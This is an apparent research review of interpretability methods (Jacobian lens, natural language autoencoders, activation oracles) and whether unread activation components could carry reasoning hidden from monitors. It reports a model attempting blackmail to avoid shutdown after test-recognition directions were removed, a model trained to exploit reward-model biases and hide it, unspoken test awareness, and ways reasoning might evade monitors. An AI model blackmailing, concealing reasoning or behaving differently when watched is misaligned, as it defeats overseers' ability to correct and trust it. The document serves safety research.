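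## How much of an activation can be translated into words?

Short lists of single words account for at most about a tenth of the variance in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations, while paragraph-length descriptions recover 60–80% of the variance in three other Claude models. Neither figure measures how much of an activation people can read, because the small part that matches single words strongly influences what the model reports and infers, and the longer descriptions contain false statements.

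### The Jacobian lens

The simplest way to turn an activation into words is to apply the model's readout to it directly, skipping the remaining layers. This method, the logit lens, works well in late layers but often gives meaningless fragments in earlier ones, where the model represents the same content differently. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a correction, the Jacobian lens, which accounts for the average effect of the remaining layers.

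A small change to an activation passes through the later layers and shifts the final vectors at that position and all later ones. The shift is roughly proportional to the change, so a d × d matrix, the Jacobian, can describe it. Gurnee and colleagues computed Jacobians on a thousand passages of 128 tokens and averaged them:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here h(ℓ, t) is the activation at layer ℓ and position t. The average covers every passage, every position t, and every position t′ from t onwards. Combining J(ℓ) with the readout vector u(i) gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary:

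v(i) = J(ℓ)ᵀ u(i)

The dot product of v(i) with an activation estimates how strongly the activation disposes the model to produce token i, now or later. Ranking the tokens by this score gives a list of words.

Averaging over many passages separates what an activation is about from how the model uses it in a particular passage. Moving an activation towards "spider" might raise the score of "8" in a question about legs, and of "web" in a sentence about a dusty attic. These effects largely average out, leaving a general increase in the score of "spider".

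When the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" direction with the one for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

The lens gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and in the last few it shows only the next token. Readable intermediate content appears between about 38% and 92% of the way through the model. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether the early layers lack such content or the lens fails to detect it.

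### The J-space and what is left over

A model has more tokens in its vocabulary than coordinates in its residual stream, so the lens directions can span the whole stream, and a weighted sum of enough of them could rebuild any activation exactly. The J-space is therefore limited to the points that a few lens directions, usually at most 25, can produce with non-negative weights.

Suppose a toy model has a width of two, with the direction (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "two", and the limit is one direction. The closest point in the J-space to the activation (3, 1) is (3, 0), which leaves a remainder of (0, 1), the direction for "two". If the limit were two directions, there would be no remainder.

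The part outside the J-space is therefore what remains of one activation after the best few words are removed. It is not a separate subspace that holds unreadable information, and subtracting 25 from the width does not give its dimension. Guda's complement, by contrast, is a true subspace with a fixed set of directions.

Gurnee and colleagues chose the limit by adding lens directions one at a time until the next one improved the reconstruction no more than a direction from an equally large random set. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, they typically reached this limit at about 25 directions. Those directions explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what the random set explained.

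Subtracting the random set's share matters because a large random dictionary can match part of any vector by chance. By a rough calculation, the best 25 of 100,000 random directions capture about 8.5% of an activation's squared length at a width of 4,096, and about 4% at 8,192. Without this correction, the readable share could appear to fall in the wider model only because chance matches capture less of its activations.

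Much of what lies outside the J-space seems to be bookkeeping. Gurnee and colleagues checked which entries of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary pointed mainly along a few lens directions. After they excluded entries that only promote the next token, the proportion that did so peaked at about 15%. Typical entries outside the J-space tracked the variable in a countdown loop, the first digit of a page range in a citation, or section headers in academic papers. This list is incomplete because sparse autoencoders miss part of each activation.

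### Are 25 words 25 ideas?

The number of separate ideas is probably much smaller than 25. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of 80 words and used the lens after each word. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present at any moment across all the middle layers, and only one or two in a single layer. When the words came from one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 appeared by the time the model had read the first few, including those it had not yet read. The model was evidently representing the category, which the lens displayed as many animal names.

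Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the work, including Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the global workspace theory of consciousness. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they and their colleagues suggest that several words may describe facets of one object or scene, and that the contents may be best understood as a single state of mind. The list experiment, which came after their first draft, supports this view.

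The lens can also miss ideas that take more than one token to name. In a test where the model had to work out an unstated concept, the lens did well on single-token concepts and much worse on longer ones. For example, it could show "phot" but not "photosynthesis". Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with a "template lens", which gets a direction for each of about 12,700 common words from passages that lead up to the word. Its success rate was about the same whether a concept took one token or four.

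Another version, the "oracle lens", uses a trained model to propose whole phrases. In Claude Haiku 4.5, these phrases explained 31% of the variance after a rescaling that gives more weight to low-variance directions. The rescaling changes what counts as variance, so this figure is not comparable with the 10% limit for single words. But it suggests that the limit comes partly from the lens's vocabulary.

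### Swapping the small part

The J-space holds little variance but has a large effect on the model's output. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues prompted the model to think of an item in a category, such as sports, and then name it. They built a vector for each concept by taking the activation just before the model's response to "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They split each vector into a J-space part, made from 16 lens directions, and a remainder. They then rescaled the two parts to the same size and used each to swap one concept for another.

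A second experiment used questions with an unstated intermediate step, like the one about the spider. The researchers found a direction for the intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it in the same way with 25 lens directions. A swap succeeded in the first experiment if the new item was among the model's top five predictions, and in the second if the answer implied by the new concept was its top prediction.

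| What was swapped | Naming an item | Unstated intermediate step |
|---|---|---|
| Lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the relevant J-space values held fixed | 0% | 6% |
| J-space part's share of the variance | 6–7% | 10–15% |

The swaps, rather than the low variance share, are the evidence that the J-space part is special. Sixteen directions chosen from 100,000 random ones would capture about 6% of a vector at a width of 4,096, close to the 6–7% measured here. The swaps also show again that variance is a poor guide to function.

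The naming result follows partly from the method, since the lens selects directions for their effect on what the model goes on to say. The second experiment is more convincing because the swapped concept was an intermediate step, not the answer. Swapping it also worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer did, so the "spider" direction was not just encoding the answer "8".

The remainder had more effect in the second experiment, with a success rate of 28%. The rate fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the new concept from entering the J-space in any layer. Later layers apparently turn some of the remainder into a form that the lens can read, so a reading at one layer may miss content that shows up a few layers later.

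The remainder may still be in use even at a 5% success rate. When the model read a Spanish passage, swapping the lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" made it name the language as French, give Victor Hugo as an author in that language, and translate "hello" as "Bonjour". But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, and it still noticed when a French sentence interrupted the text.

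An experiment on line length gave a similar result. When the model had to state the number of characters in a line, changing the lens's count from the forties to the sixties changed the model's answer from 46 to 65. When the model only had to continue the text with line breaks in the right places, no count appeared in the lens and the same change had no effect, although the model was still using the number.

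### Removing the J-space

To test a wider range of abilities, Gurnee and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks while removing the ten strongest lens directions at each position, across a narrow, medium or wide band of layers. They kept any direction whose word was among the ten most likely next tokens, so that the model could still output what it was about to say.

| Result | Tasks |
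|---|---|
| Almost unaffected, even with the widest band | multiple-choice knowledge questions, picking the odd one out, finding an answer in a passage, classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable |
| Fell well below the intact Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model | decoding a Caesar cipher, completing analogies, summarising, answering trivia questions, multi-step factual questions, translating, writing sonnets |
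| Depended on how the model answered | school mathematics problems, which suffered much less when the model wrote out its steps |

Accuracy on the multi-step questions dropped from near perfect to almost zero with the widest band. Ordinary text prediction worsened much less, and the errors tended to occur where the model had to combine clues. For example, it no longer used a botanist's nationality to predict the next word.

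Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the J-space supports flexible reasoning, while more automatic processing can do without it. The format of the tasks may explain part of the pattern. The five tasks on which performance held up need only a label or something already in the prompt, while all seven on which it collapsed require the model to produce new words. Removing word directions could make producing new words harder even when a task needs little reasoning. Trivia questions fit this explanation better than Gurnee and colleagues' own, because many need only one remembered fact. The mathematics result favours their view, since writing out the steps takes more new words but made the model less sensitive to the removal.

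Another experiment could help separate the two. Dehaene and Naccache proposed adapting a test in which people and animals learn to link two events across a delay, and Jack Lindsey, one of the Anthropic researchers, suggested a version for Claude. In this version, the first word of a sequence determines the last, so a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river". According to Dehaene and colleagues, preliminary results show that removing the J-space makes the last word harder to predict when other words separate it from the first, but not when the two are adjacent. The model has to produce the same word in both cases, so the format can't explain the difference.

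Removing the directions for particular words can also reveal what a model would do if it did not recognise a test. In a simulated office, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opportunity to blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It never did so in 180 runs, and it described the situation as a test in 71% of them. After Gurnee and colleagues removed directions for words such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation", it mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and tried blackmail in 13 of 180. It still refused in most runs, often on ethical grounds.

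### Describing an activation in a paragraph

A natural language autoencoder translates activations into ordinary prose. Its two parts, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a single activation in place of a word and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor then estimates the activation from that description alone.

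Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in two stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote summaries of many text fragments. The verbalizer learned to produce each summary from the activation at the end of the fragment, and the reconstructor learned to produce that activation from the summary.
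2. The two parts then trained together. Reinforcement learning rewarded the verbalizer for descriptions that led to accurate reconstructions, while the reconstructor learned from its errors.

They measured success as the share of variance recovered, where ĥ is the rebuilt activation and μ the average one:

1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − μ|²)

The first stage typically gave 30–40%, and the second raised this to 60–80%. A similar autoencoder for Google's open model Gemma 3 27B went from 38% to 71% in a day and a half on sixteen H100 chips.

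These shares do not directly measure how much of an activation's content is readable. In the toy model of English and German words for "cat", a description that gave only the language would recover 97% of the variance but lose grammatical number completely. The reconstructor also adds information that is not in the description. It is a copy of the original model, so it can process a summary of the text and produce an activation much like the one the text produced. The 30–40% from the first stage may largely reflect this, because the model that wrote the summaries was given the text and not the activation.

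To test whether the two parts had developed a private code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The recovered variance fell only slightly each time, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

### What the descriptions revealed in audits

Anthropic used these autoencoders to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, a distressed user wrote about drinking vodka at night and the model replied in Russian. The descriptions referred to a Russian speaker even before the word "vodka" appeared, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples. They then found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

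In another case, researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 for a problem whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and a separate analysis of its internal computation supported this. The descriptions mentioned deception only as the model gave the answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think it noticed the mismatch but had not planned to mislead.

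The autoencoders' descriptions also suggested that the model recognised tests without mentioning them. For each transcript, the researchers generated descriptions at 50 random positions in the response and counted the transcript as test-aware if any description referred to an evaluation. By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts were test-aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. The rate was 4% for real coding sessions, but both flagged conversations were about designing evaluations. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic generally lowered the measured rate.

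The method also missed cases on the blackmail test, where it flagged fewer transcripts than could be identified from the model's own statements. The model's remarks about being tested took up only a small part of a long response, and even descriptions of neighbouring tokens did not mention them.

A harder test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, which score responses during training, and to hide that it was doing so. An automated auditor with access to the verbalizer's descriptions could discover this without seeing any training data, which auditors could not reliably do with earlier tools. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model and had learned about the same biases, so some of what it wrote could have come from its own memory instead of the activation.

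The descriptions also depended on the layer. Those from just before the middle of the model mentioned reward-model bias, while those from two thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not the general idea.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the two methods by having an auditing agent judge 18 claims about six transcripts, using either the lens or the descriptions. The agent did about as well with the lens as with the descriptions on four transcripts and worse on the other two, including the Russian reply, where the lens showed no Russian words before "vodka". However, the correct answers came from earlier work with the descriptions, which gave that method an advantage.

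### False descriptions

The descriptions often include false statements about the text. One description of a passage on Korean history got the subject right but included a source that the passage did not mention. Statements about general themes were more accurate than statements about specific details, and statements that recurred at several positions were more likely to be true. Further training did not noticeably reduce the rate of false statements.

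False statements can help the reconstruction. Removing true statements worsened it more on average than removing false ones, but removing false statements related to the subject worsened it more than removing irrelevant ones. A statement that names the wrong Korean source, for example, still gives the reconstructor the correct topic, Korean history. A recovered share of 70% therefore doesn't mean that 70% of the activation has been described correctly.

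Researchers can check statements about the text against the text itself, but they can't check statements about what the model believes this way. One substitute is to change the model and see whether its output changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description of a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", rebuilt the activation from both versions and added the difference to the model. This changed the rhyme about half the time, so the description had captured something that affected the output.

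Activation oracles are language models trained to answer specific questions about an activation, such as whether it encodes the fact that the model is being tested. Their training data pairs activations with questions and known answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an autoencoder's verbalizer was a better starting point for an oracle than a copy of the model with no further training. Training the copy first to reproduce the text before the activation was simpler and often worked just as well as starting from the verbalizer.

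Another weakness of oracles is that the question can suggest an answer. Rewording a question changed their scores by up to ten percentage points. When asked why a model had given a certain answer about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented an explanation about memorable brand names. A description written without a question is less subject to such cues, so an unexpected theme in it is somewhat better evidence about the activation.

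### Does the readable share change with model size?

Neither study shows how the readable share changes with model size. The estimates of 25 active directions and at most 10% of the variance come from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether smaller models have an equally rich J-space, a proportionally smaller one, a less reliable one or none.

The researchers repeated some experiments on other models. Swapping an unstated intermediate concept worked in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5, the smallest, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Larger models were generally better at holding a concept in the J-space on request while copying unrelated text. When the researchers removed the J-space while models described their own experience, the Sonnet and Opus models continued fluently in more mechanical language, but Haiku became incoherent first.

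These results suggest that the lens works better on larger models, at least up to a point, but they don't show that it covers a larger share of the activation. The lens might do worse on a small model because the model does the same reasoning less reliably, or because it represents the concepts in ways that match single words less well.

The autoencoder results are even harder to interpret. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 recovered less variance than those for the two Haiku models throughout training, yet its descriptions did best on four of five tests of whether they contained known information. The three autoencoders had different training budgets, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn against treating them as a comparison of scale. If size did cause these differences, larger models would have activations that are harder to rebuild but descriptions that are more useful.

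The lens may cover a smaller fraction of features in larger models, because it has one direction per token and a vocabulary does not have to grow when a developer widens the model. The vocabulary of gpt-oss-120b has about 200,000 tokens, while the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 12 million live entries. If larger models mainly add features that have no one-word name, the lens would miss more of them. But combinations of words can describe far more than 200,000 things, so the effect could be small.

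Open models are best for testing this because their widths and parameter counts are public. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies how language models work internally, replicated some of the lens findings on an open model for the invited commentary. Anthropic has released code for both methods and trained autoencoders for several open models.

A controlled test would need a shared vocabulary as well as the matched conditions needed for sparse autoencoders. For the lens, it would measure the share of variance beyond chance and repeat the swaps with both the J-space part and the remainder. For the autoencoders, it would also have to count the false statements and train the one for each model size until the recovered share levels off. Otherwise, a lower share in the larger model could just mean that its autoencoder needed more training.

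## Could the unread part of an activation carry hidden reasoning?

It could, but experiments so far have not found a clear case. Some language models can work through two or three steps without writing anything down. On the simple tasks studied closely, researchers could read most of the intermediate results from the activations. But similar tools were unreliable at detecting whether a model had recognised that it was being tested without mentioning it, a task that matters more for safety.

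### Four premises

The worry that a large model might reason where no monitor can see it depends on four premises:

1. The activation has room outside the part that monitors read.
2. The model has learned circuits, meaning groups of components that work together, that write information there and read it back.
3. Those circuits do multi-step reasoning that matters for safety, such as working out how to mislead a tester.
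4. The reasoning leaves no readable trace anywhere else, whether in the text, at another layer or at another token position.

The first premise is well supported, since short lists of words and even the largest dictionaries leave part of each activation unexplained. But that part could be noise, bookkeeping or ordinary features that nobody has labelled, so its existence doesn't establish that it carries hidden reasoning.

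There is some evidence for the second premise. The Claude model that Gurnee and colleagues studied used a character count to place line breaks, although their lens did not show the count. This case does not satisfy the third premise, because counting characters is harmless. It only partly satisfies the fourth, because the count became readable when the model had to state it. Tests of the second premise need activation values that the model normally produces, because dormant directions can give misleading results.

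All four premises have to hold for the same computation, so evidence that a model counts characters in one place and solves equations in another does not establish hidden reasoning.

### Hidden from what?

People call reasoning "hidden" in three senses. It can be absent from the text the model writes. If a model immediately answers "radon" when asked which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death, it may have worked out the number 86 without writing it. Reasoning can also be absent from the output of a particular tool, as when the Jacobian lens misses a concept that takes several tokens to name. Finally, it can be absent from everything anyone could measure.

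The third sense is very hard to satisfy. Researchers with access to a model's weights can record every activation and rerun the computation with any part changed, so information that affects the answer always makes a measurable difference somewhere. But they might still be unable to interpret that information. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) note in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that transformers can in theory support undetectable steganography, which conceals a message in ordinary-looking text. In practice, then, the third sense means no available method could decode the reasoning.

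Most of the evidence concerns reasoning that does not appear in the text. For reasoning to be hidden in unread dimensions, current tools must at least fail to detect it too.

### Answering in one pass

Researchers test for unwritten reasoning with multi-hop questions, which require a model to find one fact and use it to find another. A correct answer is weak evidence of such reasoning if the model could have taken a shortcut. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "United States" just because the country and the actress often appear together in its training data.

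Early results were mixed. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that earlier models struggled with two-hop questions unless they could write out the steps. It fine-tuned models, including Llama 3 8B, on invented facts to rule out shortcuts. But models seem to combine facts learned through fine-tuning much less well than facts from their original training.

Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, therefore used natural facts and chose question types for which always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%. The models had to answer immediately. In some runs, the prompt also included the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler tokens, which carry no information about the problem.

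| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, best setting | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4, no filler | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no filler | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. But when Greenblatt supplied the facts in tables and repeated the problem, Claude Opus 4.5 followed four links more than 75% of the time. Recalling the facts may therefore be as much of an obstacle as the number of steps. The Gemini scores could be too high, because nobody can switch off that model's written reasoning. Greenblatt counted any response that included reasoning as wrong, but the service might not have reported all of it.

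Scores improved greatly between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro, but these results don't show that size caused the improvement. The developers don't publish these models' sizes, and the models' training also differed. Opus 4 also did better than the newer Opus 4.5. More training data could explain some of the improvement, since *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) found that models can learn this skill only with a lot of data. Developers have since released stronger models, so the scores may understate what current ones can do.

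### Reading the results from filler tokens

A row of filler tokens, such as dots or numbers, can improve a model's answer because each token gives the model another position at which to compute. Later positions can use the results through attention. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) examined what two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, compute at these positions.

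One task was a short system of equations, such as "if ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79?" The answer is 164, and the model has to work out that da is 81 on the way. Brauer and colleagues tried to recover such intermediate values in three steps:

1. Apply the logit lens at every filler position in the second half of the layers.
2. Subtract each token's average probability over many examples, which removes tokens that always score highly.
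3. Add up the results for each token and give the top 50 to another language model, which guesses what the first model was working on without seeing the question or answer.

The table shows the results for DeepSeek V3. "Recovered directly" means the hidden value was among the top two tokens of the relevant kind, and "with a judge" means it was among the other model's first two guesses. For the task with two facts, both values had to be among those tokens or guesses. The recovery figures cover only problems DeepSeek V3 solved.

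| Task | Accuracy without filler | Accuracy with filler | Recovered directly | Recovered with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall a fact and add a given number | 54% | 72% | 85% | 94% |
| Recall two facts and add them | 21% | 24% | 35% | 82% |
| Recall a name and give one of its letters | 61% | 70% | 67% | 93% |
| Solve a system of equations | 31% | 61% | 82% | 83% |

The reasoning is therefore hidden from anyone who reads only the text, but a simple tool can detect most of it. In the two-fact task, the first number tended to appear at early filler positions, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, both numbers were usually present but the sum was missing.

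The judge probably supplied some of the answers itself. When Brauer and colleagues replaced the two true numbers in the list with random ones as a control, the judge still named both true numbers 39% of the time. It may have worked them out from other words in the list, such as the names of elements. The direct figures are safer evidence of what the activations contain.

To test whether the model uses these contents, they took what later tokens read from the filler positions in one problem and transplanted it into another. When the task was to recall one fact and add a number, with 100 dots as filler, the transplant raised the first problem's answer from 96th to 11th in the model's ranking. In the two-fact task, transplanting only the 12 positions where the first number was readable had 93% of the effect of transplanting all the filler positions. The other 41 positions had little effect.

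Information at those 12 positions clearly matters, but the transplant moved the unread directions along with the readable ones, so it can't show which of them carried the effect. The tasks also have intermediate results with simple names, such as "81" or "tungsten", and an intention to deceive may not produce such a clear token. The method cannot detect computation in attention patterns or in directions that the readout ignores.

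The study also gives a little evidence about the effect of model size. Kimi K2 has about the same width and number of layers as DeepSeek V3, but about 1 trillion parameters instead of 671 billion. Without filler, Kimi K2 did better at adding two facts (27% against 21%) and worse at the equations (18% against 31%). A controlled comparison would vary width, depth and total parameters separately while keeping the training data fixed.

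### Depth as a limit on serial steps

A standard transformer can do only a limited number of sequential steps before it writes a token. Layer 10 can use what layers 1 to 9 computed at the same and earlier positions, but it can't use anything from layer 11. A result from a late layer can return to the first layer only through a written token. Filler tokens don't remove this limit, because they add positions that are processed in parallel, each through the same number of layers.

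Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the limit with opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of simple operations between points that people can read, such as written tokens. Each operation takes at most two inputs, so adding eight numbers takes three levels. The first adds four pairs, the second adds two pairs of results, and the third adds the last two. Adding n numbers takes about log₂ n levels, so doubling the width adds just one level to each such sum.

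Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for standard transformers:

depth ≈ layers × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Here d is the width, S is the number of tokens in the context, and the logarithms are rounded up. With 131,072 tokens, the formula gives about 2,600 for Llama 3 8B and 6,900 for Llama 3 70B. Almost all of the increase comes from the 70B model having 2.5 times as many layers. Doubling only the width of the 8B model would add 5%. Added width therefore lets a model compute more in parallel but adds hardly any sequential steps.

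Depth also grows slowly in practice. Sheffield and colleagues found that across open models it rises roughly as the number of active parameters to the power 0.26, so ten times as many active parameters give about 1.8 times the depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' bounds for Gemma 3 grow at a similar rate, from 4,490 for the 1B model to 11,662 for the 27B. Sheffield and colleagues get 1,954 for the 1B model, but the two groups allow different basic operations, so their numbers are not comparable.

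None of these figures measures the number of reasoning steps. About 12,200 levels of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's depth come from a repeated normalisation that operates on only 16 numbers at a time and has no learned parameters. Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their measure.

One argument is that many dangerous plans, such as setting up an unauthorised copy of a model inside a company, need long chains of reasoning. A model with limited depth would have to write some of that reasoning down. Results in complexity theory support this, since some planning problems probably have no shallow solution. But those results describe how difficulty grows with problem size, and they don't give a safe number of layers. Some harmful behaviour may also need very few steps. For example, a model could easily recognise a test and decide to behave well in one forward pass.

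The limit also depends on the architecture. Some experimental models feed an activation back into the first layer instead of a written token, which multiplies the depth by the number of repetitions. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, revises many tokens together over several rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports that the model's depth is 28.6 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model if people can't read the intermediate states passed between rounds, but only 1.1 times if they can.

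Sheffield and colleagues report that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, a widely used OpenAI model, is substantially less useful to monitors than that of earlier models. They think a deeper architecture could be part of the reason, but the cause is unclear. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

### Do deeper models use their added layers for new steps?

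A deeper model could spread the same computation over more layers instead of taking more steps. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) tested this with Qwen 2.5 models of 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. For every pair of layers, one from each model, the researchers trained a linear map to predict the larger model's activation from the smaller one's. The predictions were best between layers at the same relative depth, such as the middle of each model. If the larger model had used its extra layers for new steps, its later layers should have been harder to predict.

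In tests on Llama models, harder questions did not appear to use more layers. Neither the number of hops in a question nor the difficulty of a mathematics problem changed which layers mattered most. Skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B changed the current prediction but had little effect on the computation at later tokens, so those layers seem mainly to refine the prediction of the next word.

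This is good evidence against the idea that every added layer brings another step of reasoning. But the linear maps could have missed new computations in the low-variance tail, because Csordás and colleagues measured the error over the whole activation. The tests of difficulty also used only 20 examples per level.

The equations experiment suggests the opposite. Even without filler, Brauer and colleagues found the given number in earlier layers of DeepSeek V3, then the intermediate values, then the final answer in later layers. The model seems to compute each result from the previous one as the activation passes through the layers. Csordás and colleagues saw something similar in small models trained from scratch on mathematics, so the architecture allows it, though pretrained models may differ in how much they do it.

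### A model that marks the tests it recognises

A model might behave better when it recognises a test, as the blackmail experiment suggested, and it might not mention that it recognised the test. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests more often than Opus 4.5 when asked afterwards (45.5% against 12.5%), but mentioned them less often without being asked (2.3% against 11.0%).

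This is hard to study because researchers don't know when a silent model has recognised a test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tried to solve this by training a model to leave a mark. They started with Qwen3.5-27B and trained it in two stages:

1. They fine-tuned it on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models called X100, which add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe someone is testing them.
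2. The model now added the symbol, but it also discussed tests at length in its written reasoning. Another model edited those passages out, and Donnelly and colleagues trained the model to prefer the edited versions.

When the system prompt identified the model as an X100, it marked 99.7% of its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, but mentioned in its reasoning that the question looked like a test in only 17%. It marked 5% of its answers to the harmful requests in HarmBench, which rose to 94% when the prompt described the conversation as an evaluation and fell to zero when the prompt ruled that out. The mark therefore depends on the idea of a test, not just on the format of the question.

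Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the mark from activations that came before it. They built the detectors from the original Qwen model, so the detectors contained no information about what the symbol meant. The table gives the results for the best version of each detector, measured just before the model began its reasoning. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 0.7 means a marked response gets a higher reading than an unmarked one 70% of the time.

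| Detector | Real user chats | Reasoning puzzles | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Activation oracle | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

EvalAwareBench and Triggers are sets of prompts for studying test awareness, and none of the detectors clearly beat chance on Triggers. These scores are somewhat too high, because each comes from the best of many versions. On the reasoning puzzles, the first word of the prompt alone could predict the mark with a score of 0.97, so a detector could do well there just by recognising the format.

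The recognition may have been readable even though these detectors were poor. The mark mostly followed signs of an exam question, such as multiple-choice answers, and rarely suspicion about why someone was making a request, so a detector for "evaluation" in general might have measured the wrong thing. The model might also have recognised some tests only later in its reasoning. A probe trained directly on the mark would better test whether the information was there.

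One direction was a poor detector, with a median score of 0.49, but adding it to the activations at several layers raised the rate of marks on HarmBench from 5% to 41%. Although adding the direction changes the model's behaviour, the model may not normally use it to recognise tests.

The study therefore shows that awareness can be missing from most of the text and from the output of several tools, but not that the awareness was unreadable or involved several steps of reasoning. The model rarely added the mark when acting as an agent, even after being told it was being evaluated, so the results may not apply to the settings where hidden awareness would be most dangerous.

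### Must useful information be easy to read?

The best argument against hidden reasoning is that a model can use information only if later layers can read it. Apart from rescaling, feed-forward neurons and attention both start with linear maps, so a linear probe with the same weights could read whatever they respond to.

This applies even to information that is not linearly readable where the model first stores it. Suppose a model stores two bits, a and b, and what matters is whether they differ. No linear classifier gets all four combinations right. But two neurons can compute the answer as

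ReLU(a + b) − 2 × ReLU(a + b − 1)

The XOR of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Once a layer writes the result into the residual stream, a linear probe can read it. A monitor that covers every layer should therefore be able to find the information where the model uses it, even if it is hard to read earlier. The swapping experiments on Claude are consistent with this, because the unread part had much less effect when the researchers kept the new concept out of the readable part at every layer.

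Hidden circuits would also take up some of the model's limited capacity to compute features, so a model is unlikely to keep a separate set of them unless training rewards it.

The weakness of this argument is that a suitable probe can exist without anyone knowing its weights. Llama 3 8B has about 460,000 feed-forward neurons, and each may respond to an unnamed mixture of features. To train a probe, researchers need examples of what they want to detect, and examples of unspoken test awareness are very hard to get.

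The best argument for concern, however, starts with how models came to reason over filler tokens. According to Brauer and colleagues, a 2023 study found no benefit from replacing written reasoning with dots, but later models did better with filler without any training for it. Kimi K2.5 can also write its own filler. When it did, its accuracy on the equations rose from 29% to 39% with 25 dots and to 46% with 25 counting tokens. An ability to keep plans or intentions out of readable form could similarly develop before researchers thought to look for it.

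Training may add to the risk. Sheffield and colleagues point out that developers often put some pressure on models not to express harmful thoughts, for example by changing their training after a monitor finds such thoughts in the written reasoning. If a model stops writing these thoughts but still has them, they must occur somewhere else. Most successful attempts to read activations used harmless tasks with known answers, so they offer little reassurance about models under such pressure.

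Long hidden plans seem unlikely in standard transformers, because the model has few steps before it must output a token. A short unspoken judgement is much more plausible, and the unread part of the activation could help store it. A probe could detect such a judgement in principle, but that is little help to a monitor that lacks the right probe.

### Results that would count against each side

If models could do their unwritten reasoning with only the readable part of their activations, that would be strong evidence against hidden reasoning in the unread part. To test this, researchers could decode the intermediate results in a filler-token task, rebuild the activations from those results, and replace everything else with its average value. If accuracy held up, the unread part would not be carrying the reasoning in that task. Researchers would need to repeat the test with plans and intentions,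 and with models that training had pushed to conceal them.

If a model solved a multi-step problem but probes trained on the correct intermediate answers failed at every layer and position, that would be evidence against the reassuring view. Researchers would still have to show that the unread part affected the model's answer. They could swap it between two prompts while holding the readable part fixed, and check whether the model gave the answer implied by the other prompt.

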